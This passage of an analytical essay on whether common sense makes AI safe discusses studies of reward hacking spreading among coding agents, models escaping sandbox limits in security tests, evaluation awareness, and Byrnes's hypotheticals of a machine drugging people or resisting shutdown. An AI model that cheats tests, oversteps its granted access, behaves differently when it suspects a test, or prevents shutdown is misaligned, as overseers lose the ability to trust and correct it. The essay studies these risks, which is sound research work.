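where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*. P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is how highly the agent's goal ranks that outcome. Common sense improves P. The robot waiter, for instance, learns that a guest who finds a cockroach in the wine is almost certain to be disgusted. If U counts only the number of glasses served per hour, the robot will still hand over the glass, because fetching another takes time. If U also subtracts ten points for each disgusted guest, the same prediction sends the robot back for a clean glass. Making P more accurate does not change U.

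The thesis is only that a machine could be both very intelligent and indifferent to people. This refutes the claim that a machine will respect our wishes just because it understands them. It does not show that a machine trained on human writing is likely to be indifferent, and the case for restraint depends on that too. The thesis also has exceptions that favour building common sense into machines. A machine cannot aim at fairness without a concept of fairness, so some good goals are available only to machines with a reasonable amount of common sense.

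Another weakness of the formula is that it separates beliefs from goals. Engineers can build a program that way, but a language model has no separate component for U. Its knowledge and dispositions are mixed together in the same billions of numbers, so it looks more like Loosemore's web of weak constraints than like the machines he criticised.

### How a machine might learn a complicated goal

The philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that a machine with a complicated goal could keep its goals sharply separate from its knowledge. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) begins with Bostrom's example of a machine that maximises paper clips. He points out that this goal leaves open whether to count staples, paper clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy that they snap at once, or clips that nobody can ever use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into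 more clips. No programmer could answer every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

People seem able to learn new final goals by reasoning. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value good cheer above money, and readers think he is better for it. But an argument that goes back to the philosopher David Hume makes this kind of learning sound impossible. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, that reason must appeal to a deeper standard, which was its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen argues that people fill in a vague aim by looking for coherence, meaning a good fit between the possible versions of the aim, the ways of achieving it and everything else they believe. A machine that did the same would be reasoning about what to aim for as well as how to achieve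 it.

A coherent agent is not necessarily a decent one. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula could seek the greatest possible suffering with perfect consistency. So Petersen adds an argument about what makes someone the same agent over time. It starts from the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who minds pain as much as anyone, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel, so she also has to hire thugs to drag her there. Hortense works against her own future self, and Petersen takes this to show that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its later selves.

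The boundary of a self is blurred for software, which can copy itself, split, swap memories and build successors. It may not matter whether a later program is the same agent or a descendant. Petersen argues that the boundary between a machine and its makers is blurred too. The makers began the project that the machine is carrying on, so their intentions help determine its goal. They wanted clips for holding paper together, and a machine that understands this will make useful clips and stop. The makers' goals are in turn tied to other people's goals. The machine therefore ends up looking for the most coherent way to take everyone's goals into account, which Petersen considers ethical reasoning, or very close to it.

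The backward step is the weakest. A woman may know why her parents wanted her to be a doctor, and owe her whole upbringing to that plan, and still become a musician. Knowing where a purpose came from gives her something to think about, but she can drop it without being incoherent. A machine could likewise treat its makers' intentions as merely a fact about its history.

Petersen gives his argument only about a 30% chance of being right. It relies on five claims he finds in Bostrom and one of his own, and if each of the six is 82% likely given the ones before, the probability that all six hold is 0.82⁶, or about 30%. He also concedes that the argument does not apply to a superintelligence with a simple goal. If programmers could specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip exactly and tell the machine to make as many as possible, it would have nothing left to learn about its purpose, and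 "we would still be in serious trouble".

### Knowing, obeying and going on obeying

These writers partly talk past one another, because they are answering different questions:

- Does the machine know what people want?
- Can developers get it to act on that knowledge?
- Will it go on doing so in new situations, under pressure and as it becomes more capable?

Davis makes a good case for answering yes to the first question and treats the second as a detail. MIRI disagrees with him about the second. Petersen offers an answer to the last question. He argues that a coherent machine would keep correcting its goal by looking at what its makers meant.

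Machines can now largely identify what people want, at least where people agree. Delphi's moral judgements satisfied most human checkers, and the agents that deleted databases could state the rules they had broken.

Developers also train models to act on this knowledge by getting them to give answers that human judges prefer, or that fit written principles such as Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. These methods mostly work in ordinary use, which is much closer to what Davis expected in 2014 than to what his critics expected. LeCun's plan to hard-wire a machine's drives is another approach to the same problem.

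Researchers may also be able to aim for less than the whole of human morality. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motives that matter most for safety are those that make a machine reject opportunities to go rogue. These motives need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in every dangerous situation the machine actually meets. Davis's rule about the admirable dead is similarly modest, since it only forbids things.

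Researchers can test whether a model will keep obeying, which is the hardest question to answer by argument. Several groups did so in 2026, with mixed results.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Developers often reward coding models for writing code that passes automated tests. Passing a test is a simple goal of the kind Petersen worried about, and a model can reach it by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined how this behaviour spreads from one AI agent to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

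Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong. For example, the task might be to write a program that adds numbers, with a test that expects 2 and 3 to make 6. Correct code would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by adding a special case that returns 6 for those two numbers. The instructions forbade such tricks and told each agent to write "ABORT" and explain the problem if it could not complete the task as specified.

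Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 and gave each team a shared file listing the code teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

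A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file and included two more OpenAI models. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

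Reviews and warnings did not eliminate cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. In another, Vaid added a note saying that the test was known to be faulty. This cut cheating from 86% to 44% with gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with gpt-5.6-luna.

Seeing an accepted cheat could also make agents more likely to cheat on a later problem. When agents started a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39% of cases, so the effect faded without the original conversation.

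Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. The agents saw no label indicating that anyone had accepted the cheat. The share of cheats still rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

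These agents were given the rule, and most of them followed it when they worked alone. Their behaviour changed when they worked with others, even though they understood the rule just as well. This is strong evidence against the idea that a machine that knows what people want will reliably do it.

An advocate of common sense might answer that the agents had misjudged what people wanted. The agents often said they copied earlier cheats because those cheats had been accepted. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Vaid measured an internal signal associated with statements that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent told that it may cheat, agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, while those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The label seems to have worked as partial permission.

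But people often make this inference. A new clerk who sees the company pay colleagues' padded expenses concludes that nobody takes the rule seriously. Reading such signs is part of social common sense. Vaid suggests that models may have learned to conform from human writing and from training that rewards them for pleasing people. If so, giving machines more human common sense could make them more likely to join in wrongdoing. Vaid also considers a more mundane explanation, that the file simply showed agents a method that worked when every honest attempt failed.

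All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the figures may not carry over to other kinds of work. Vaid tested only one of Anthropic's models, so the figures also don't show that the company's models are generally immune. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

### Fewer violations and more suspicion of tests

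Anthropic's strongest models have had trouble staying within another kind of limit. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

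Two months later, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported much better results. Anthropic had tested its models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which it deliberately weakened so that they could get out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

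Mythos 5.2 was also more capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The more capable model broke its limits less than a twelfth as often, so greater capability does not have to bring more disobedience.

But Mythos 5.2 is also good at noticing tests. It voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

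Anthropic has also looked for such suspicion inside the model. In its audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested had shaped an actual choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company offered little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

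A little algebra shows why the missing estimate matters. Let s be the share of tests that a model recognises. Let t be the rate at which it breaks the rules when it recognises a test, and d the rate when it does not. The rate that testers observe is then

observed rate = s × t + (1 − s) × d.

If recognising a test makes no difference to the model's behaviour, t and d are equal, and the observed rate of 3.1% is also the true rate in real use. If the model instead behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, t is 0 and d is 3.1% divided by (1 − s). In that case, d is about 5.4% if the model recognises 43% of tests, and about 78% if it recognises 96%. A low observed rate therefore becomes much weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use as models get better at recognising tests. These figures are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, because the 43% and the 96% come from other tests, and a model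 may consider that it is being tested without believing it.

Recognising a test takes common sense. A robot waiter would need a lot of everyday knowledge to find it odd that all the guests carry clipboards, nobody is drinking and every glass on the tray has something wrong with it. Similarly, an AI model may suspect a test when someone has left a password exactly where an agent with bad intentions would look. Claude's perfect record in Vaid's experiments is open to doubt for the same reason, since a problem with an impossible test looks rather like a trap and Claude may have recognised it as one.

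A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if it behaves the same way regardless, a property that cheema calls evaluation invariance. Claude's Constitution calls for this, and says it is prudent for a model to act as if the consequences may be real. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including in real work, might be well behaved everywhere. The danger grows as the model learns to tell tests from real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

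### When mostly good behaviour is not enough

The results from 2026 partly support both sides. The advocates of building were right that machines could come to understand human rules, and that developers could use this understanding to improve the machines' behaviour. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time and also chose experiments best in TasteVal, and Mythos 5.2 is more capable than the model it improved on. A machine can be both clever and obedient, at least at the level of ability that machines have reached so far.

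However, these improvements do not support premise (c) as it stands. Vaid's agents all had the same rule but differed in whether they followed it. Vaid thinks alignment training may partly explain the difference between models. Common sense improves safety by letting developers say what they want in ordinary words, but something else has to make the machine comply.

The pessimists go further and doubt that good behaviour today proves much about a superintelligence. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI might act nicely 95 percent of the time for many reasons that would not turn out well for humanity. For instance, it may be imitating nice people or have learned that niceness earns approval. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that alignment will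 save us, partly because they expect AIs to form goals that conflict with human ones.

Small failure rates also add up over many opportunities. If a machine has a million independent opportunities to do something irreversible, and a one-in-a-million chance of taking each, the chance that it does so at least once is about 63%. Society can tolerate that risk when the worst result is a lost database, but not if a single failure would give a superintelligence permanent control.

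On their page, Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a superintelligence that has learned every human value except the love of novelty, and so makes everyone repeat the same best day for ever. They think this outcome is implausible, because engineers skilled enough to get that close could almost surely stop the machine from going ahead. But the example shows why Davis asks only that a machine refrain from what decent people would condemn. Such a machine can be wrong about novelty because it leaves people free to change their own lives, whereas a machine that runs the world has to get everything right.

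Even Davis did not want to rely on the machine's restraint alone. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons, and he wanted every robot to contain a sealed device that would cut its power on a signal, or even set off a small grenade. He thought the robot probably could not find out how the device worked and certainly could not block it. But a person has to send the signal, and a robot that understood people well enough might persuade that person not to send it.

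## Two designs for common sense that are meant to be safe

The device that Davis wanted to seal inside every robot works only if a person decides to use it. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, would rather build safety into the design that gives the machine its common sense. Both want machines to learn a world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen next or what an action would lead to. LeCun would connect this model to goals that the machine cannot change, while Bengio would give the machine no goals.

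### Common sense as a collection of world models

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) contrasts a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a self-driving system that learns by trial and error and may need thousands of attempts to discover that taking a bend too fast can cause a crash. The teenager already has a model of how heavy things move. LeCun describes common sense as a collection of such models, which people and animals use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. The models also help them fill in what their senses miss and avoid dangerous mistakes in new situations.

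LeCun thinks text is a poor source of such models. In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 20 million bytes a second passing along the optic nerves. That makes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much data as a large language model of the time learned from. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he used the comparison again at a Paris conference in July 2026. It probably overstates the child's advantage, since an hour of looking at a bedroom wall supplies many bytes but little new information.

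Video is also hard to predict in detail; nobody can say, for example, where each piece of a dropped cup will land. LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which turns what the camera sees into an abstract description and predicts the next description instead of the next picture. It can predict "broken cup on the floor" and ignore the position of each piece.

The world model is one of five main parts in the design:

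- Perception estimates the present state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions.
- The intrinsic cost gives each state a number for how bad it is, much as pain or hunger does in an animal. Engineers write this part, and learning cannot alter it.
- The trainable critic learns from stored experience to predict the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later.
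- The actor proposes series of actions and searches for the best one.

A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a "configurator" adjusts the other parts to the task.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the resulting states s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The actor then looks for the series with the lowest total cost,

F = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T),

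where the cost C of each state is its intrinsic cost plus the critic's estimate. The machine carries out only the first action or the first few, looks at the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers have controlled machines in roughly this way since the 1950s. The difference is that LeCun's machine learns its world model and part of its cost from experience.

In LeCun's design, the world model supplies P, the probabilities of outcomes in the formula for expected utility, and the cost module supplies U, with the sign reversed. A language model mixes the two, but LeCun's design keeps them separate. The same world model would therefore work equally well with a cost module written for kind goals or cruel ones, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis. For safety, LeCun relies on what engineers write in the cost module, not on premise (c), the claim that common sense would make a powerful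 machine safe.

### Clearing a dinner table

One of LeCun's favourite examples is that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one go, which no robot could do when he gave the lecture. Suppose a robot with his design has six things to carry to the sink, including a carving knife, and a small child is sitting on the floor between the table and the sink. On a made-up scale, the robot gets 1 penalty point for each step, because of the energy it uses, and 10 for each thing still on the table at the end. It could walk straight past the child in 4 steps, go round in 7, or leave everything where it is. Walking straight past gives the lowest penalty, so the robot does that.

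In the 2024 lecture, LeCun proposed adding guardrails as penalties that nothing can change. They apply to every predicted state along the way, while the task objective applies to the final state. For example, engineers could add a penalty of 100 for every state in which a blade is within a child's reach.

| Plan | Cost without guardrail | Guardrail charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight past the child | 4 | 100 | 104 |
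| Walk round the child | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Leave everything on the table | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The robot now walks round. If a chair blocks that route, leaving the table alone has the lowest cost, so the robot waits until the child moves. The critic accounts for what may happen after a plan ends. If a plan leaves the knife at the edge of a low shelf, nothing bad has happened yet, but a critic that has learned what tends to follow can add to the plan's cost.

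This is a good answer to Levesque's complaint that nobody can write down everything in advance. One short guardrail covers many kitchens because the world model predicts where the blade will be and how far a small arm reaches. Common sense makes the machine safer here by determining when the guardrail applies.

A large enough task can outweigh any guardrail that is just one more number in a sum. In the example, if there are twelve things on the table and the way round is blocked, the robot carries the knife past the child, because that adds 104 to the sum and leaving the things adds 120. Engineers could make the penalty for carrying a knife past a child infinite, but a robot that can never be quite certain what a child will do might then never pick up a knife.

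Uncertainty causes a similar difficulty. LeCun's planner can judge a plan by its average outcome or its worst. Suppose the child is asleep in a chair beside the direct route, with a 1% chance of waking and reaching out. On average, this risk adds a penalty of 1, which brings the direct route's total to 5, and the robot takes it. If the robot plans for the worst case, the total is 104 and it takes the detour.

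In the 2022 paper, LeCun fixes each intrinsic cost but lets the configurator change its weight, so that the machine can concentrate on different goals at different times. If the weight on blades falls to a hundredth, a cost of 100 falls to 1. A guardrail therefore needs a fixed weight as well as a fixed definition. Because planning is slow, the machine can also train a fast "policy" to imitate its plans. The policy acts directly on what the machine perceives, without using the world model or the costs. A robot that has cleared the table a hundred times might rely on such a policy, and if no child was on the floor those times, the policy may not steer it around one.

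### AMI Labs and the leaky sandboxes

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs, in Paris. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), investors put $1.03 billion into the company in March 2026, valuing it at $3.5 billion before the investment. This was reportedly the largest first funding round for a European start-up. In early June the company had about a dozen staff and no product. It is developing systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes its world models as intended for industry. In late May, LeCun's research circle released two papers, one proving a formal result about JEPA and the other finding current world models brittle.

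The company exists partly because LeCun believes language models are a dead end. In his 2024 lecture he called them "doomed", because if each word has a chance e of leaving the path to a correct answer, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is the same formula as the one for long tasks, and it fails for the same reason, which is that a model that notices its mistakes can go back and correct them. He also listed mathematics, reasoning and planning among the things such models do badly. By October 2026 he had made an exception, saying at an event in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software, as reported by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Those two fields matter most for automating AI research. If language models can do that research without JEPA, a safe cost module in LeCun's machines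 will not protect anyone from systems built on language models.

LeCun does not think people need much protection. He told *Fortune* that he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their limits, including the one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and he blamed the sandboxes, which he called "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the hack.

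Better containment would have helped, for instance in the AISI test where Mythos 5 had internet access, but the model's disposition mattered too. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 broke its limits far less often than Mythos 5 did. Vaid's agents disobeyed their instructions, which forbade the cheating.

LeCun's diagnosis also raises a doubt about his own design. A guardrail is a kind of sandbox inside the machine. If skilled engineers leave holes in a sandbox, they will probably leave some in the cost module, and the actor could find them as it searches for the lowest-cost plan.

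### What to write in the cost module

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, thinks the design fails here. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable machines, but he objects that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost to make the machine care about people.

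The drives LeCun suggests include hunger, pain and curiosity. All three would give a capable machine a reason to seek power. If it wants a full battery and foresees that people may refuse to recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them or to find a way to recharge without asking. Byrnes says that removing the three drives would not be enough. A machine may need curiosity to learn, and even wanting to design a better solar cell gives it a reason to acquire resources and stay switched on. Treating the machine kindly would not solve the problem either, because sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and those feelings do not make them repay kindness with kindness.

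LeCun also suggests social drives, such as enjoying people's company, praise and joy, and disliking their pain. His paper describes these drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers might build them. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings into one score, with pain lowering it. They train a neural network to predict the score for any frame, then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

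Suppose the machine then straps people into beds and gives them an endless supply of heroin and morphine, until they deliriously keep thanking it for leaving the drip on. The network may give this scene its highest possible score, because the machine is interacting with people who seem joyful, praise it and are not in pain.

This resembles Loosemore's nanny with the dopamine drip, and his reply was that an intelligent machine would recognise the plan as the result of an error. LeCun's machine might well recognise that its engineers had meant something else, but its cost module cannot change, so the plan's score would stay the same. LeCun makes the module unchangeable to stop the machine drifting towards bad behaviour, and this also preserves any mistake the engineers made at the start. More common sense would only help the machine find the plan and carry it out.

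An easier way to get a good score is to fool the network. In another of Byrnes's examples, the machine notices that films of happy people improve its score, starts making its own, and discovers that certain odd textures score better than any real scene could. The film is harmless until somebody wants to switch it off, which the machine then has a reason to prevent.

The critic has a similar weakness. It has to score plans unlike anything the machine has tried, and the actor picks the plan with the best score, which is often one the critic has overrated. Suppose all plans are equally good and the critic's errors are random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of ten plans will seem about 1.5 units better than it is, the best-looking of a thousand about 3.2, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9. A stronger planner examines more plans, so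 the critic tends to overrate the plan that planner chooses by more.

Byrnes considered adding a penalty for unfamiliar plans. He saw some promise in the idea but no way to apply it without crippling the machine's ability to learn and invent.

His objection is weaker against narrow guardrails. Engineers can write a rule about blades and children without defining human happiness, and a household robot will not search through a million ways to clear a table. A few dozen well-tested rules like this might make such a robot acceptably safe. They would not be enough for a machine that can invent new technology, because engineers cannot list the harms of inventions that do not exist yet.

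### Replies to Byrnes

Ivan Vendrov replied that the cost module does not receive raw video. According to LeCun's paper, its input is the machine's own description of the world, from perception or from the world model, so strange textures in a film would be less likely to fool it. Byrnes granted that this might ease one of the two problems, but thought it created others. People would have to rate the machine's internal descriptions, which are much harder to read than video. For example, someone can feel physically well and be in distress, and the right rating might depend on which of these the description captured. The descriptions also change as the world model learns, while the cost module stays frozen, so it could come to misread them.

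Roman Leventov suggested ways to address both difficulties. Separate networks could translate the machine's descriptions into ordinary text for people to check. The world model could also learn slowly enough for the translators, the critic and the public to keep up, perhaps changing little over any five-year period. He later wrote a post arguing that a modified form of LeCun's design might be alignable, and another on training it with examples from a language model playing an exemplary person. The training idea looks better now than it did in 2023, because language models have become good at stating what people want. The slow schedule would be hard to keep, because quick learning is LeCun's main reason for wanting world models, and a company that updated its machines every five years would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

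Peter McCluskey asked why engineers would need people's ratings when a network could learn to predict human feelings from a lot of video. Byrnes answered that engineers could not query a network trained to predict the next frame for how anyone feels. They would still have to train it on some rated examples, which he regarded as routine. The hard part comes later, when a capable planner starts looking for flaws in the trained network.

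### Whether the rest of the research should wait

Byrnes anticipated the defence that LeCun's paper is a sketch and that every part of it needs more work. He asked readers to imagine a proposal to engineer a new intelligent species that had only a few vague sentences on whether the species would care about people. He thought nobody should treat that question as one detail among many, and that researchers who meet a problem of this kind should stop all other work in the programme until they have solved it.

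He gave two main reasons. First, the problem may have no solution, in which case the research can only produce instructions for building something dangerous. Human kindness suggests that a solution exists, but people may become kind only by growing up with a human body in a human community, which engineers could hardly reproduce. Second, the problem may take a long time to solve. If researchers finish everything else first, they could learn how to build a callous machine before they know how to build a friendly one that might help defend people against it.

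Byrnes's case for restraint is more precise than the general argument because he specifies which work should wait. In LeCun's design the world model is the common sense, so Byrnes is asking people to stop building common sense until they can write a safe cost module. His argument concerns the order of research and is a special case of what later writers and funders call differential development. He also thought researchers already knew enough to start on the cost module and encouraged LeCun to do so.

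The weak point is testing, because it is hard to find the flaws in a cost module without a machine that exploits them. Small robots and simulated worlds would help, but the failures Byrnes fears come from much more capable planners. Some work on world models may therefore have to go alongside work on costs. That would justify modest experiments, but it would be harder to justify a billion-dollar company on the same grounds.

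LeCun sees no need to wait. In Seoul he called AI domination of the world science fiction and said that no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. But a manufacturer has to show that a new jet is safe before it carries passengers, which is closer to Byrnes's order of work than to LeCun's. 박 also reports him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, though in 2024 he had said that such models were not controllable and that safety should come from design, "not by fine-tuning".

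The problem of the cost module remained open in 2026. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February post about artificial superintelligence, links to Byrnes's objection, as does *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July. The second title refers to the approach Byrnes had thought possible in principle, which is to learn how human kindness works and build the same mechanism into a machine.

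### A predictor without goals

Bengio would avoid the problem by leaving out the cost module. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. Its world model generates theories to account for the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They foresee using it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and help researchers build superintelligence more safely.

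They reason that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning things it is able to do. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have no effect on the world. Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but have few affordances and no goals. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where Bengio leads the research, takes it as a design principle that a system can have any depth of understanding without preferring one outcome to another.

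Bengio thinks language models do not meet this standard because developers train them first to imitate people, who have goals, and then to give answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes both steps.

The first change is that Scientist AI tries to explain what people write, including their wishes, lies and fears, whereas a language model learns to imitate it. Suppose a parent has written online that toddlers never touch knives. Scientist AI takes as fact only that a parent wrote this, and has to explain why. Perhaps toddlers really never touch knives, or perhaps the parent has been lucky. The system gives each explanation a probability based on everything else it has read, including hospital records. When someone later asks whether toddlers touch knives, it should give its own estimate rather than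 what a parent would be likely to say.

The second change, which the paper calls consequence invariance, is that training never rewards an answer for its effects. Developers give the system a fixed set of data and score it only on how well it explains that data. If it tells a worried parent that the kitchen is safe, it gets no credit for the parent's relief. Developers may later record what happened and use it as ordinary data for a new system, but they may not use it to choose between versions of the current one. A laboratory could follow this rule more easily than a business, since businesses usually keep the versions that customers like.

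The system can also act as a guardrail for a robot like the one clearing the table. Before the robot moves, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the robot acts with the odds if it does nothing. Suppose the chance that the child gets hurt is 1% if the robot carries the knife past and 0.1% if it waits. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, and the natural logarithm of the first is about 2.3 higher than that of the second. If the designers have set the limit on this difference at 1, the guardrail blocks the move. Unlike LeCun's guardrail, this one blocks the move no matter how many dishes are left to clear, because the comparison does not include the value of the task.

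### How strong the safety argument is

A predictor could still be dangerous if training happened to produce one with a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, and prove a bound under stated assumptions:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of possible predictors that are dangerous among those that fit the data equally well, at any level of fit. C is the most that training could multiply that fraction by. As a made-up example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

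The argument that R is small is that a predictor could cause serious harm only by calling many dangerous steps safe, with false answers that fit together. If a plan needs ten false reassurances and each has a one-in-ten chance of arising by accident, all ten arise together once in ten billion times. The argument that C is small is that nothing in training rewards harmful results, so training should not favor those rare predictors.

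The calculation with ten reassurances treats the errors as independent, but errors often share a cause. A predictor that has wrongly learned that toddlers never touch knives will give the same false reassurance in every kitchen, so ten false reassurances are as likely as one misconception. The paper puts such accidental patterns into C and assumes they stay within limits. Whether they do is an empirical question, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that the researchers propose for testing their assumptions.

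Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers hidden goals in the predictor but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or interactions between predictors. They also acknowledge that the data may not contain enough information to reveal a hazard. They specify what the system that labels the training data must achieve, but have no finished method for achieving it. They cannot rule out that the network holds beliefs it never puts into words. They argue that a planner hidden in this way would have to appear in the system's explanations or produce a persistent pattern of errors that training penalises.

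In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computing brings the system closer to it. If true, this would be an important difference from LeCun's machine, which would use more computing to search longer for flaws in its cost module.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

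The most serious objection is that anyone who has a good predictor can easily make it part of a system that pursues a goal, even though the predictor has none. The 2025 proposal describes how a user could do this by asking which action would best achieve some goal, carrying it out, telling the system what happened and asking again. For the dinner table, a short program could ask which movement gives the best chance of a clear table in ten minutes, send that movement to a robot, add the new camera picture and repeat.

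That arrangement is very close to LeCun's machine. The predictor corresponds to his world model, the goal in the question to his cost, and the program that repeatedly queries the predictor to his actor. Leventov suggested using a method associated with Bengio as the world model in LeCun's design. Bengio's proposal therefore supplies the part of LeCun's machine that is hardest to build and leaves out the cost and the actor, which somebody could add later.

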